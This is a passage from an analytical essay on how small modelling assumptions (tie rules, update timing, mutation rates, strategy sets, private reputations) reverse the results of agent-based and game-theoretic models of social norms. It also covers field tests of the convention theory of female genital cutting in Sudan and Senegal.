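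Macy and Sato accepted the correction in 2010 and wrote that they would now use Will's version. But they found that mobility mattered again if agents learned more slowly. The original model and Will's version both used a learning rate of 1.0, the highest possible. At 0.5, where each outcome changes an agent's inclinations half as much, trust in strangers nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, then fell as mobility rose further.

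| Version | Effect of rising mobility on trust in strangers |
|---|---|
| Original program | Slight fall, then a rise, then a breakdown from about 0.9 |
| Will and Hegselmann's rebuild | Rise without a breakdown |
| Will's version without the extra rule, learning rate 1.0 | No effect |
| The same version, learning rate 0.5 | Near doubling up to 0.2, then a fall |

Macy and Sato explain that fast learners settle into comfortable local relationships before they have learned to judge strangers, and then abandon the market. This is plausible, and the highest possible learning rate, 1.0, was an odd choice. However, they lowered the rate once they knew that 1.0 produced no effect, and success at 0.5 doesn't show how wide a range of rates would work. Will had already noted that the model was highly sensitive to small changes in the learning procedure.

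The disagreement also affects the warning about high mobility. In the original model, trust did not fall until mobility reached about 0.9. In the 2010 version, which corrected a few lines of code, it starts to fall above 0.2. Macy and Sato consider this more realistic because measured mobility in the rich countries of the OECD is below 0.3. If the model's mobility setting is equivalent to these measured rates, some countries may already be past the point where trust starts to fall. I would not advise any government to act on either version.

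### Cooperators and defectors on a grid

Nowak and May's 1992 model, also published in *Nature*, places players on a grid, where each cooperates or defects. Each player plays its eight neighbours and itself. A cooperator scores 1 point against a cooperator, and a defector scores more, for instance 1.85. All other encounters score 0. After each round, all players simultaneously copy the strategy of the highest scorer among their neighbours and themselves. Defecting scores at least as well as cooperating against any opponent, yet cooperators survived, in constantly changing patterns. When defectors scored 1.85 against cooperators, cooperators made up about 32% of players from most starting positions. The mathematician Karl Sigmund saw the results as evidence that territoriality favours cooperation among living things.

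Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reproduced one of these patterns on a 99-by-99 grid that started with a single defector in the middle. They then let players update one at a time, reasoning that members of social groups seldom all act at once. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. The same happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

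The scores along a straight border between a block of defectors and a block of cooperators show how the timing can matter so much. Each defector on the border touches three cooperators and scores 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. Each cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it scores 6. The border defectors therefore copy the cooperators. If they all do so at once, a whole row becomes cooperative and the border moves forward but stays straight.

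Now suppose only one defector on a straight border switches to cooperating. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three and score 7.4, while its cooperating neighbours score at most 7. If it updates again before its neighbours change, it goes back to defecting. Updating one at a time therefore hinders the cooperators' advance along straight borders. It does not stop defectors from advancing at corners, because a defector at the corner of a block touches five cooperators and scores 9.25, which is more than any cooperator can earn.

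Nowak and colleagues responded in 1994 by testing the model under more conditions, including one-at-a-time updating, and found that cooperation could survive in many of them. But Grilo and Correia point out in *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?* that Nowak's team presented the results as pictures of the grid, which makes it hard to measure how much the timing of updates affected cooperation.

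Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm give figures that help settle the dispute. At a payoff of 1.85, cooperation collapsed after any one of four changes:

- players updated one at a time;
- players no longer played against themselves;
- two defectors earned 0.1 points from each other instead of nothing;
- players chose a strategy at random 5% of the time, which left about 3% cooperating, mostly through those random choices.

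At a payoff of 1.3, however, more than half the players cooperated in the long run even with all four changes at once. Nowak and colleagues were therefore right that a grid can sustain cooperation without synchronized updating, although the original demonstration did depend on it, as Huberman and Glance had argued.

Grilo and Correia found that how much the timing of updates affects cooperation depends on how players imitate each other. In one version, each player looked at one random neighbour and copied it only if it was doing better, with a probability that grew with the difference in payoffs. Cooperation then stayed about the same whether all players updated together or only a tenth of them did. Timing mattered much more when players sometimes copied less successful neighbours. In their earlier work with that kind of rule, updating at different times usually increased cooperation, and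 reduced it only when players almost always copied the best neighbour. They also consider strict one-at-a-time updating artificial, since in real groups some people, but not all, decide at the same moment.

### A conclusion that survived

Axelrod's conclusion about his simpler norms game, which has no metanorms, held up better. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed that the norm collapses in the long run, which Axelrod's own five runs had hardly established. With 64 possible strategies and 20 agents, the program has 64²⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁶, too many to calculate how often each occurs. So they analysed a simplified mathematical version of the game and used simulations to check its predictions.

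### How often do rebuilds fail?

Most agent-based models have never had such a test. Hales, Rouchier and Edmonds (2003), in *Model-To-Model Analysis*, observed that researchers rarely compared models or built on each other's. *Making models match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) reported that most models, apart from a few classics, had never been replicated by anyone but the original developer. Yet Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning simulation models*, had already developed "docking", a method for testing whether two models can produce the same results, and Axelrod (2003), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, especially emphasised replicating other people's simulations. The 2003 and 2007 judgements about how rarely this happened are old, and practice may have improved since.

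Too few replications have been published to calculate a meaningful failure rate. If the tag model, the trust model and the grid model count as failures and the simple norms game counts as a success, three of the four failed. Even if these four were a random sample of all models, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 19% to 99%.

The three disputed models are not a random sample either. All of them appeared in *Nature* or the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and reported surprising results, which makes people more likely to rebuild them. Publication also skews the sample. Will and Hegselmann complained that a researcher who successfully replicates a model has nothing new to publish. Macy and Sato did not think this made replication a waste of effort, but they added that critics have strong incentives to find fault and therefore raise false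 alarms.

Such filters can have a large effect. Suppose researchers rebuild 50 models and 10 of the rebuilds fail, a rate of 20%. If they publish nine of the failures but only four of the 40 successes, 69% of the published rebuilds are failures. Other biases make failures look rarer than they are. A researcher may give up on a model because its description is too vague or its code is missing, or may blame a mismatch on their own mistake. Those cases go unrecorded, and they may well involve the worst models.

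What counts as a failure also matters. Edmonds and Hales reproduced the tag model's main figures, and Huberman and Glance reproduced the pattern on the grid. Both would count as successes if the only test were whether the published result could be reproduced, but in both cases the broader conclusion depended on a detail that its defenders had not treated as important.

These cases show that a model can have such dependencies even when its authors are experts and the journal is prestigious, and that a published description may omit a rule on which the result depends. They cannot be used to estimate how likely the result is to be wrong for a model that nobody has independently rebuilt. They are, however, a good reason to rebuild such a model before basing a claim about AI on it, and to vary the ties, the timing and the learning rate while doing so.

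## Why do small changes of assumption reverse results?

A researcher can correct a stray line of code or an odd rule for ties, but careful work can't settle every modelling choice. Every model of a norm needs a starting population, a source of new behaviour, a list of strategies that agents may use, and an assumption about what agents know about one another. Changing any of these can reverse a result even if the program contains no mistakes. For example, changing the mutation rate reversed a result when Galan and Izquierdo reran Axelrod's metanorm model.

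### Where the population starts

In 1992, the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a model in which group members punish anyone who breaks a custom and anyone who fails to punish. According to Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), the model shows that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever that behaviour's other effects on the group, and that which behaviour becomes stable depends on historical accident.

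The fishing village of 20 households can show why. Suppose a custom costs each household 4 points per season to follow. Some households are enforcers, which follow the custom and punish every household that doesn't. Each punishment takes 1 point from the enforcer and 3 from its target. The remaining households neither follow the custom nor punish anyone. If there are $K$ enforcers, each of them loses $4+(20-K)$ points, and each of the other households loses $3K$. Enforcers therefore score higher when

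$$24-K<3K,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K>6.$$

With seven or more enforcers, other households copy them until the whole village follows the custom. With five or fewer, the enforcers disappear.

The custom's effect on the village doesn't change this calculation. Whether the custom protects the fish stock or requires burning one boat a year, every household shares the benefit or harm equally, so it cancels out when households compare scores. Households that follow the custom but leave the punishing to others could still undermine it, since they would keep the points that enforcers lose by punishing. Boyd and Richerson's extra assumption matters because it has enforcers punish these households too, so each loses $4+3K$ points, which is more than an open violator loses.

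If a modeller makes each household an enforcer with probability one half, about 94% of runs start with at least seven enforcers, and the modeller may conclude that punishment sustains customs. If the probability is one in ten, about 0.2% of runs start with that many, and the same program seems to show that punishment never gets started.

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes a well-known case of this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. "Tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. A population in which everyone plays tit for tat is stable if games last long enough, but so is one in which everyone always defects.

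The payoffs show where the boundary lies. Suppose games last ten rounds on average. Tit for tat then earns 3 points per round against itself and 0.9 against a constant defector, which earns 1.3 against tit for tat and 1 against its own kind. If $x$ is the share of tit-for-tat players, they do better when

$$3x+0.9(1-x)>1.3x+(1-x),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x>\tfrac{1}{18}\approx 5.6\%.$$

If games last only two rounds on average, the starting share of tit-for-tat players needed for cooperation to spread rises to 50%. A large population that starts with 10% tit-for-tat players, and in which players only copy more successful strategies, will therefore end in full cooperation in the longer games and full defection in the shorter ones.

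Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, think modellers gave up too early on predicting cooperation in particular. They question whether real people punish those who merely fail to punish, and point to another model by Boyd and Richerson in which punishment makes free riders contribute. If punishers gain enough from these contributions to make up for what they lose by punishing, some of them survive alongside free riders and cooperators who don't punish. But punishment in such a case "cannot exceed a modest frequency" (Henrich and Boyd 2001), because others can benefit from it without punishing anyone themselves.

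Krasnow and colleagues built simulations on the same idea. Once a punisher catches a free rider, the free rider cooperates whenever that punisher is around, and agents can evolve to punish only some of the time. Cooperation then evolved easily, even in sizeable groups. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of arbitrary customs, since punishing benefits the punisher only through what the target does next. But the agents cannot punish cooperators, which Krasnow and colleagues acknowledge and leave for later work.

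Real norms also vary under similar conditions, so it is not a defect for a model of norms to have several possible outcomes. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from more than 300 Indian villages on how landowners and labourers divide the harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. They also cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with temporary price wars. The prices varied across 1,000 runs with identical parameters. Anagnou and Salge call a behaviour a norm only if similar communities can end up behaving differently. If they always end up with the same behaviour, the structure of the situation explains it. A modeller should therefore report how often each outcome occurs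 and from which starting points, because a single run that ends in cooperation gives almost none of that information.

### Where new behaviour comes from

Mutation makes a model's long-run behaviour independent of its starting point, as it did in Axelrod's model. In 1993, the economists Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, used this to predict which of several conventions a population would follow most of the time if mutations were very rare. But Bergin and Lipman proved in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (1996) that such predictions depend on how the mutation rate varies from one state of the population to another.

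In one example, 12 agents choose between two conventions. Two agents get 3 points each if both follow the better convention, 2 each if both follow the worse one, and nothing if their choices differ. In each round, every agent plays all the others, using whichever convention would have scored higher against their choices in the previous round. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it uses the other convention instead, which counts as a mutation.

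Suppose everyone follows the worse convention and five agents mutate at once. Each of the other seven now sees five agents on the better convention and six on the worse. Switching would earn it 5 × 3 = 15 points and staying 6 × 2 = 12, so it switches. The five mutants switch back, because each saw only four others on the better convention, but a round later everyone adopts it. Four mutants would not have been enough, because the remaining agents would have earned 12 points by switching and 14 by staying.

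Leaving the better convention takes eight simultaneous mutations. The four agents that haven't mutated would then earn 3 × 3 = 9 points by staying and 8 × 2 = 16 by switching, so they switch. After only seven mutations, the population would return to the better convention.

For small $\varepsilon$, the chance of leaving the worse convention in a given round is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^5$, and the chance of leaving the better one to $\varepsilon^8$. At a mutation rate of 1%, the population is about 1.6 million times as likely to leave the worse convention as the better one, so it follows the better one nearly all the time.

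Now suppose that agents mutate less often around the worse convention, at a rate of $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$, while the payoffs and how agents respond to them stay the same. The chance of five simultaneous mutations is then proportional to $(\varepsilon^2)^5=\varepsilon^{10}$, which is smaller than $\varepsilon^8$. The worse convention now prevails, and with $\varepsilon$ at 1% the population spends about 6,000 times as long in it as in the better one.

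| Mutation rate around the worse convention | Chance of leaving the worse convention | Chance of leaving the better convention | Convention that prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$, as everywhere else | about $\varepsilon^5$ | about $\varepsilon^8$ | Better |
| $\varepsilon^2$ whenever fewer than five agents follow the better one | about $\varepsilon^{10}$ | about $\varepsilon^8$ | Worse |
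| $\varepsilon^2$ only when all 12 follow the worse one | about $\varepsilon^7$ | about $\varepsilon^8$ | Better |

For the reversal in the last row, the lower mutation rate has to cover the worse convention's whole basin of attraction, meaning all the states from which the population would return to it without further mutations. If the lower rate applies only while everybody follows the worse convention, a single mutant restores the usual rate. That mutant appears with a chance of about $\varepsilon^2$, and in the next round five agents can mutate at the usual rate, with a chance of about $\varepsilon^5$. The product is $\varepsilon^7$, so the better convention still wins.

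In Bergin and Lipman's own example, changing the assumption about mutation rates leads to a better outcome for everyone. Two players get 8 points each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. In a mismatch, the player of the second action gets 4 and the other gets nothing, which makes the second action safer. With equal mutation rates, a large population spends nearly all its time on the safer action, although everyone would earn more on the other. But Bergin and Lipman see little reason for people to experiment when they already earn the highest payoff in the game. If the mutation rate around that outcome is $\varepsilon^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, a large population spends nearly all its time there instead.

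The theorem covers far more than games with two conventions. For any model with finitely many states, and any long-run pattern that is possible in it without mutation, some choice of small mutation rates will bring the model as close as one likes to that pattern. This holds whatever form mutations take, within a few mild conditions. So adding mutation can narrow down the predictions only if the mutation rates are restricted.

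The theorem does not overturn the usual prediction if the mutation rates in different states stay in a fixed proportion as they all shrink towards zero. Agents could mutate a hundred times less often around the worse convention, and the better one would still prevail if $\varepsilon$ were small enough. But a simulation runs at a particular rate, which may not be small enough. In the 12-agent example with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, cutting the rate around the worse convention to a twentieth of that is enough to make that convention the more common one.

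Real mutation rates may not favour a bad convention. In the 12-agent example, an agent that makes a mistake loses 3 points per partner at the better convention and 2 at the worse one, so careful agents would probably make fewer mistakes at the better one. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, revisited Bergin and Lipman's result with a model in which players influence their own error rates. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, explains that in an earlier version players weighed the losses from mistakes against the effort of avoiding them. They made fewer mistakes at the equilibrium that the 1993 models select, which supports the original prediction. Kolstad attributes this to players' attention to their losses rather than to the effort of avoiding mistakes.

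This reply works for conventions, but it may not work for enforced norms. A harmful norm with harsh penalties could well discourage experiments more than a useful norm with mild ones, and a modeller who gives both the same mutation rate rules out this possibility.

Modellers also have to decide which strategies can mutate into which. Most let any strategy mutate into any other with equal probability. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) instead described each strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by three binary digits: what it does first, what it does after its partner cooperates, and what it does after its partner defects. A mutation could flip only one digit, much as in Axelrod's program. With this restriction, tit for tat was the most common strategy under a much narrower range of conditions, and constant defection overtook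 it at a much lower strength of selection.

### What the agents are able to do

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) offered an explanation of how costly punishment gets started, using a model in which players could stay out of the joint project. In *The Roots of Punishment*, a Scientific American article, team member Karl Sigmund described the model as a game of cops and robbers that the robbers win when participation is compulsory and the cops win when it is optional.

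To see how the option to stay out helps, suppose five players can each put 1 point into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally among those who take part. If all five contribute, each gains 2 points. A defector contributes nothing but still gets a share. A loner stays out and receives a guaranteed 1 point. A punisher contributes, then fines each defector 1 point and loses 0.3 points per fine.

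A single punisher among defectors does badly because it is the only contributor and gives up points to fine four others. But loners earn 1 point while defectors earn nothing, so loners replace defectors. Once everyone is a loner, two punishers who happen to meet can start a project and gain 2 points each, with no defectors to exploit them.

When mutations are rare and selection is strong, the population nearly always consists of a single type, and the model reduces to a few transitions in a population of size $N$:

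- a loner who appears among defectors always takes over;
- a contributor or a punisher who appears among loners takes over half the time, since it earns no more than they do until it finds a partner;
- a defector who appears among contributors always takes over;
- contributors and punishers can replace each other only by chance, with probability $1/N$, because they score the same when nobody defects.

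Balancing these flows gives the share of time that the population spends as each type:

$$\text{defectors}:\text{loners}:\text{contributors}:\text{punishers}=1:1:1:\left(1+\tfrac{N}{2}\right).$$

With 100 agents, everyone is a punisher 94% of the time. Punishers last because no other type can outperform them, and the population moves away from them only by drifting slowly towards agents who contribute but don't punish.

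Whether punishment increases cooperation in this model depends on who may punish whom. Agents can contribute, defect or stay out as loners. In *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) let each type punish or spare contributors, defectors and loners in any combination. This gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies, of which Hauert and colleagues had included four. With all 24, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment (punishment of contributors) over a wide range of parameters. According to the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), cooperation fell back to about the level it had reached without punishment.

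Loners who punish contributors are the main reason for the reversal. Suppose two contributors meet three such loners in a group of five. The project earns each contributor 2 points, but three fines leave each with −1. Each loner keeps 0.4 points after imposing two fines. Contributors therefore cannot spread, and once they are gone, the loners lose no points on punishment. Only drift can then remove these loners, and the same protection made punishers so successful in the smaller model.

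In García and Traulsen's 2012 paper, at the strength of selection that Rand and Nowak had used, the population spent more than 60% of its time in three of the 24 strategies. The most common was the familiar strategy of contributing and punishing defectors, but it no longer dominated. The next most common was staying out and punishing contributors, followed by defecting and punishing loners.

People sometimes punish others for helping, which is known as antisocial punishment. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), which models how a public responds to those who defend institutions, cites experiments in sixteen participant pools where antisocial punishment was widespread. In some pools it cancelled the benefit of punishment, and it tended to be more severe in places with weak civic norms and a weak rule of law. *The evolution of punishing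 institutions* (2020) argues that modellers have no prior reason to leave antisocial punishment out.

Antisocial punishers can also change a model's results without taking over the population. In the group-structured model of *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012), they reduced the range of starting populations from which groups reached cooperation. A modeller who left them out would therefore overestimate how easily a norm becomes established, even if it remained stable afterwards.

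Later models brought cooperation back by adding further assumptions:

- In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), agents interact with neighbours, and defectors who leave antisocial punishment to others undermine those who pay for it.
- Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, treats the resources for punishment as a public pool, in a second game that follows the first.
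- García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allow all strategies and find that coordinated punishment can emerge, although antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits its stability.

Each of these supports a claim only about a particular kind of group, so none restores the simple claim that the freedom to stay out is enough.

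Assumptions about mutation change the result here too. García and Traulsen (2012) changed the four-type model to make loners less likely to mutate into any other type, reasonably, since people who avoid risk hesitate to join a risky project. Making these mutations 100 times rarer raises the loners' share in the ratio above from 1 to 100. A population of 100 agents then spends about 65% of its time with everyone staying out, and only a third with everyone punishing.

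No modeller can include every strategy, and leaving some out doesn't always matter much. García and Traulsen (2025) propose checking a model by adding every strategy of the same complexity as those under study. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the usual set of tit for tat, constant cooperation and constant defection overstates cooperation, because two of the three cooperate. Adding all the other strategies that react only to the partner's last move had a "modest but noticeable" effect, and cooperation still evolved. They add that the check is harder for interacting AI agents, because their makers are unlikely to disclose fully how the agents work. An agent with a different internal design may be able to deviate in ways that nobody thought to list.

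### What the agents know about each other

Many norms work through reputation. People help others who have earned a good reputation by helping the right people. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity because the reward comes from a third party.

The simplest version, image scoring, gives anyone who helps a good reputation and anyone who refuses a bad one. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts, later theorists found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help by mistake. This is partly because a person who rightly refuses to help a cheat also loses their good reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa then searched systematically for norms that can withstand errors and identified eight, which became known as the "leading eight", that also take the recipient's reputation into account.

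Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone shares the same opinion of each person. The results for stern judging, one of their eight norms, depend heavily on this assumption. Under stern judging, people approve of helping someone good and of refusing to help someone bad, and they disapprove of the reverse.

Suppose everyone follows stern judging and watches every act, but each observer privately misjudges an act with a small probability $e$. Anna and Ben watch Carl decide whether to help Dora. Carl acts on his own opinion of her. Anna and Ben each approve of Carl if their own opinion of Dora matches his. If they agree about Dora, they will also agree about Carl, unless one of them makes an error. If they disagree about Dora, only one of them can share Carl's opinion, so they will disagree about Carl too.

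Disagreements therefore pass from one person to the next, and errors keep adding new ones. If $d$ is the probability that two observers disagree about a given person, then after the next judgement it is

$$d'=d+2e(1-e)(1-2d).$$

The added term stays positive until $d$ reaches one half. With an error rate of 1%, members of a group that starts in full agreement disagree about 17% of the time after ten judgements of each person and 43% after fifty. A lower error rate slows the growth of disagreement but doesn't stop it.

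At $d=1/2$, opinions are no more informative than coin tosses. Someone who never helps gets a good reputation half the time, as often as someone who follows the norm, but gives up nothing to help others, so nothing sustains cooperation. With a shared public record, $d$ stays at zero. A mistaken entry can still harm someone, but they can recover their good reputation with their next act.

Stern judging is an especially clear example, though the leading eight norms are not all weakened equally. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* summarises several studies in which these norms become less effective when people judge for themselves on noisy information, because early disagreements affect later judgements and can multiply. According to *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, many theoretical models use public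 reputations, meaning that everyone holds the same view of a given individual.

One repair is to grade reputations on a scale instead of labelling people only good or bad. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reputations and the amount of help can both take any value in a range, while opinions remain private, noisy and incomplete. Cooperation can then survive small disagreements if the benefit of help is large enough relative to its cost. The required ratio rises when opinions respond weakly to what people see, or when help responds weakly to opinions. Seeing only some of the acts mostly affects how the group reaches its final state, rather than the state itself. The leading eight norms also differ in how fast groups using them recover from a single disagreement.

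The result is local, meaning it concerns a group already close to full cooperation. It doesn't show that such a group could arise from a mixed population. According to the paper, remembering finely graded reputations for everybody would also overburden people. Memory would be less of an obstacle for software agents with a database.

Conversation could also limit disagreement, and the equation for stern judging gives a rough estimate of how much is needed. If two observers who disagree settle the matter half the time after each judgement, then with an error rate of 1%, disagreement levels off at about 2% instead of climbing to 50%. If they settle it only a tenth of the time, it levels off at about 13%. The group can therefore do without a central authority as long as some process brings opinions together faster than errors drive them apart.

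### When a reversal is a finding

Bergin and Lipman say their theorem could mean either that it is futile to predict long-run behaviour by adding mutations, or that modellers need to find out why mutations happen and derive the rates from that. The second, more hopeful reading also suits the other cases. A model that gives opposite results with public and private reputations is a good basis for saying that reputation sustains cooperation where people's opinions of one another stay aligned, though not for saying that it does so in general. The narrower claim is also easier to check.

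Some reversals point to a remedy. Anagnou and Salge discuss high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to react milliseconds faster than their rivals. Between Chicago and New York, a new cable cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Budish and colleagues modelled this race as a consequence of markets that process orders continuously. In their model, the race disappears when the market instead collects orders and settles them in frequent batches. For a regulator, this is the model's most useful result, though someone who only wanted to predict the race might see it as fragility.

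Anagnou and Salge also use sensitivity to assumptions to test whether a pattern among agents is a norm. They propose removing the agents' ability to reward or punish one another and checking whether the pattern disappears. If it does, the agents' reactions were maintaining it. If it persists, the researcher has to ask whether such reactions maintained it earlier, or whether it came from the environment or, for language models, from training.

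A reversal can teach us about real norms only if the assumption behind it corresponds to something in the world. A field researcher can find out whether villagers discuss each other's conduct, whether outsiders punish those who contribute, or how many households would have to enforce a custom before others joined in. But a program's rule for breaking ties between equal scores has no counterpart in a village for a researcher to observe. When a result depends on a choice of that kind, the modeller has learned something about the program, but still has to find out whether any version of the result holds without it.

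## Have norm models predicted how people behave?

Norm models have made several correct predictions about people, but all the clear successes come from laboratory games in which the experimenters set the payoffs. The prediction that most influenced policy, about female genital cutting, failed when researchers tested it in Sudan. How much a success counts depends on whether the modellers predicted it before the data existed or built a model to match results they already had.

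### Fitting a result and predicting one

Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, studied whether punishment works better when people also state the norm. They put 144 students in Valencia into 36 groups of four. In each of 30 rounds, every student decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to a common pot. In rounds 11 to 20, members of twelve groups could fine one another, members of another twelve could send messages about how much one should contribute and why, and members of the last twelve could do both. Each unit of punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

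In rounds 16 to 20, students who could both fine each other and send messages contributed 14.5 tokens on average, compared with 10.7 with fines alone and 9.9 with messages alone. They also punished far less often than students who had only fines. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups that later got both options already contributed 2 tokens more than the fines-only groups in the first ten rounds, when all groups played by the same rules. That is about half of the later gap of 3.8 tokens.

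Andrighetto and colleagues then built a simulation whose agents were motivated both to do whatever had earned them more and to follow the norm. The motive to follow the norm grew stronger when other agents obeyed it, talked about it or punished violations. The simulation produced the same ranking of the three conditions, and also less punishment where agents could send messages.

This is a fit, because the simulation was meant to check that its results resembled the students'. A fit shows that the two motives could produce the pattern, but other mechanisms might too. For example, the messages may simply have told students what the others were about to contribute. The simulation also failed to match the last ten rounds, when cooperation fell faster among the agents than among the students. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that people actively resist such a decline, which is plausible, but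 they added this explanation after seeing the mismatch. To make a prediction with the model, they could fix its settings, simulate an untried condition, such as messages first and fines later, and only then run that condition with people.

### Female genital cutting

Female genital cutting is the removal or injury of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and death. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argued that it persists as a convention of the marriage market. Parents who think the practice is harmful still cut their daughters, because if one family stops alone, its daughters may not find husbands.

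Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, put a simple version of this argument into a model. Some families cut their daughters and want cut wives for their sons, while the others do neither. Families meet at random, and a marriage takes place only if both follow the same practice. A marriage is worth $b$ to each family, and cutting costs a family $c$, which is less than $b$. If $x$ is the share of families that cut, a cutting family can expect $bx-c$ and a non-cutting family $b(1-x)$. Cutting is therefore better when

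$$bx-c>b(1-x),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad x>\frac{b+c}{2b}.$$

If a family gains 10 points from a marriage and loses 2 by cutting, the threshold is 60%. When more than 60% of families cut, the rest have a reason to start, and when fewer do, those who cut have a reason to stop. So the model predicts that nearly everyone in an intermarrying group cuts or nearly no one does. It also predicts that a campaign can end the practice without persuading everyone. In this example, if slightly more than 40% of families stop together and the rest know about it, the rest should stop too.

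Mackie's main evidence was the end of footbinding in China. In the rural area of Tinghsien, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919, though the custom had survived official bans for centuries. Reformers elsewhere in China had founded societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Mackie knew this history when applying the model to it, so the result is a fit rather than a prediction. The fit was also open to dispute, because Mackie acknowledged unpublished survey work by Hill Gates, whose respondents almost never recalled any campaign against footbinding. Gates thought the custom declined because factory goods replaced what women with bound feet had made at home.

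But Mackie also forecast, in a 1996 article, that similar pledges would help end genital cutting in Africa. In July 1997, Malicounda, a Senegalese village of about 3,000 people, publicly renounced the practice. The following February, representatives of 13 villages with 8,000 inhabitants did the same. Mackie reports in *Female Genital Cutting* that the villagers had never heard of the article. This is encouraging for the theory, although the account describes declarations and public opinion, not measured rates of cutting. The Malicounda women had also taken a long education programme, run by the organisation Tostan, that covered women's health, so the effects of the pledge and the lessons are hard to separate. In Mackie's favour, ten of the 13 villages had not taken the programme but were persuaded by emissaries from a neighbouring village.

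The theory spread quickly among aid agencies. Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues (2011) mention reviews that found progress slow and called for programmes based on theories of behaviour change. The convention model was one such theory. UNICEF published a special series on social norms and harmful practices. According to Efferson and colleagues, agencies were spending millions of dollars a year on such programmes. Their staff would persuade families one by one and, once they thought they had persuaded enough, hold a festival where those families publicly gave up cutting.

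Efferson and colleagues tested the all-or-none prediction in 2013, in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may hide cutting from outsiders, so the researchers didn't rely on asking them. During a routine medical examination, doctors asked about 2,300 girls starting primary school whether they had been "purified", the local word for cutting. Photographers also photographed the girls' feet, because families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on the toenails for weeks.

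One community had an estimated cutting rate of 100%, and the other 44 had rates between zero and 100%. When the researchers ranked the communities by rate, they found no gap between cutting and non-cutting communities. A statistical model with a separate rate for each community fitted far better than one with two types of community, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

The convention model could still fit a village that contains two separate marriage markets, one where everyone cuts and one where nobody does, so Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and some said no. The researchers then extended the model to allow separate markets and families that don't mind whom their children marry, and it still had no stable mix of cutting and non-cutting families. They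 also gave 2,260 adults a test of implicit attitudes, which measures how readily a person associates cut or uncut girls with positive words. Two coexisting norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one.

The theory says the change happens fast, so it would be an odd coincidence if the researchers had arrived while the practice was collapsing across 44 communities. A better defence of the theory is that Gezira is one state, and families elsewhere may depend on each other's choices much more. Efferson and colleagues say that marriage prospects could still matter to some families in their study, but they reject the simple story in which every family keeps the practice because the others do.

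Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar that their study did not test whether public declarations work. The study does give a reason to doubt that they do. In *Female genital cutting is based on private values rather than social norms* (2015), Vogt warns that a declaration may bring together only the families who already wanted to stop.

In Colby College's *Beyond the Tipping Point*, a researcher who studied five generations of women later proposed that each household has its own threshold. One household might stop when half the community has stopped, and another only when 70% has.

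Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 30 never cut, 20 will stop once 25 others have, and 50 will stop once 70 others have. The first 30 persuade the next 20, and then the process halts with half the village still cutting. If a declaration wins over ten more families, no others follow, but if it wins over 20, the remaining 30 stop too. This version can explain both the mixed communities in Gezira and a sudden collapse in Senegal, but it can also explain almost any other rate if the modeller is free to choose the thresholds afterwards. To test it, researchers would have to measure families' thresholds first and then predict which villages will abandon cutting. Mackie mentioned in 1996 that some families might object to a custom more strongly than others, but the all-or-none prediction comes from treating families as alike.

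*The Seduction of Applied Conformity* describes a film experiment that gives some idea of what else matters to families. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr showed versions of a Sudanese family drama in 122 communities and measured the attitudes of 7,729 participants. The characters argued about health, religion and femininity in one version, about marriage prospects in another, and about all of these in a third. A week later, the third version had the clearest effect, improving attitudes to uncut girls by about 0.11 on a scale from −2 to 2. The version about marriage alone improved them by about 0.07. The difference between the two could easily be chance, and the experiment measured attitudes, not behaviour, so it is only weak evidence that marriage is one motive among several.
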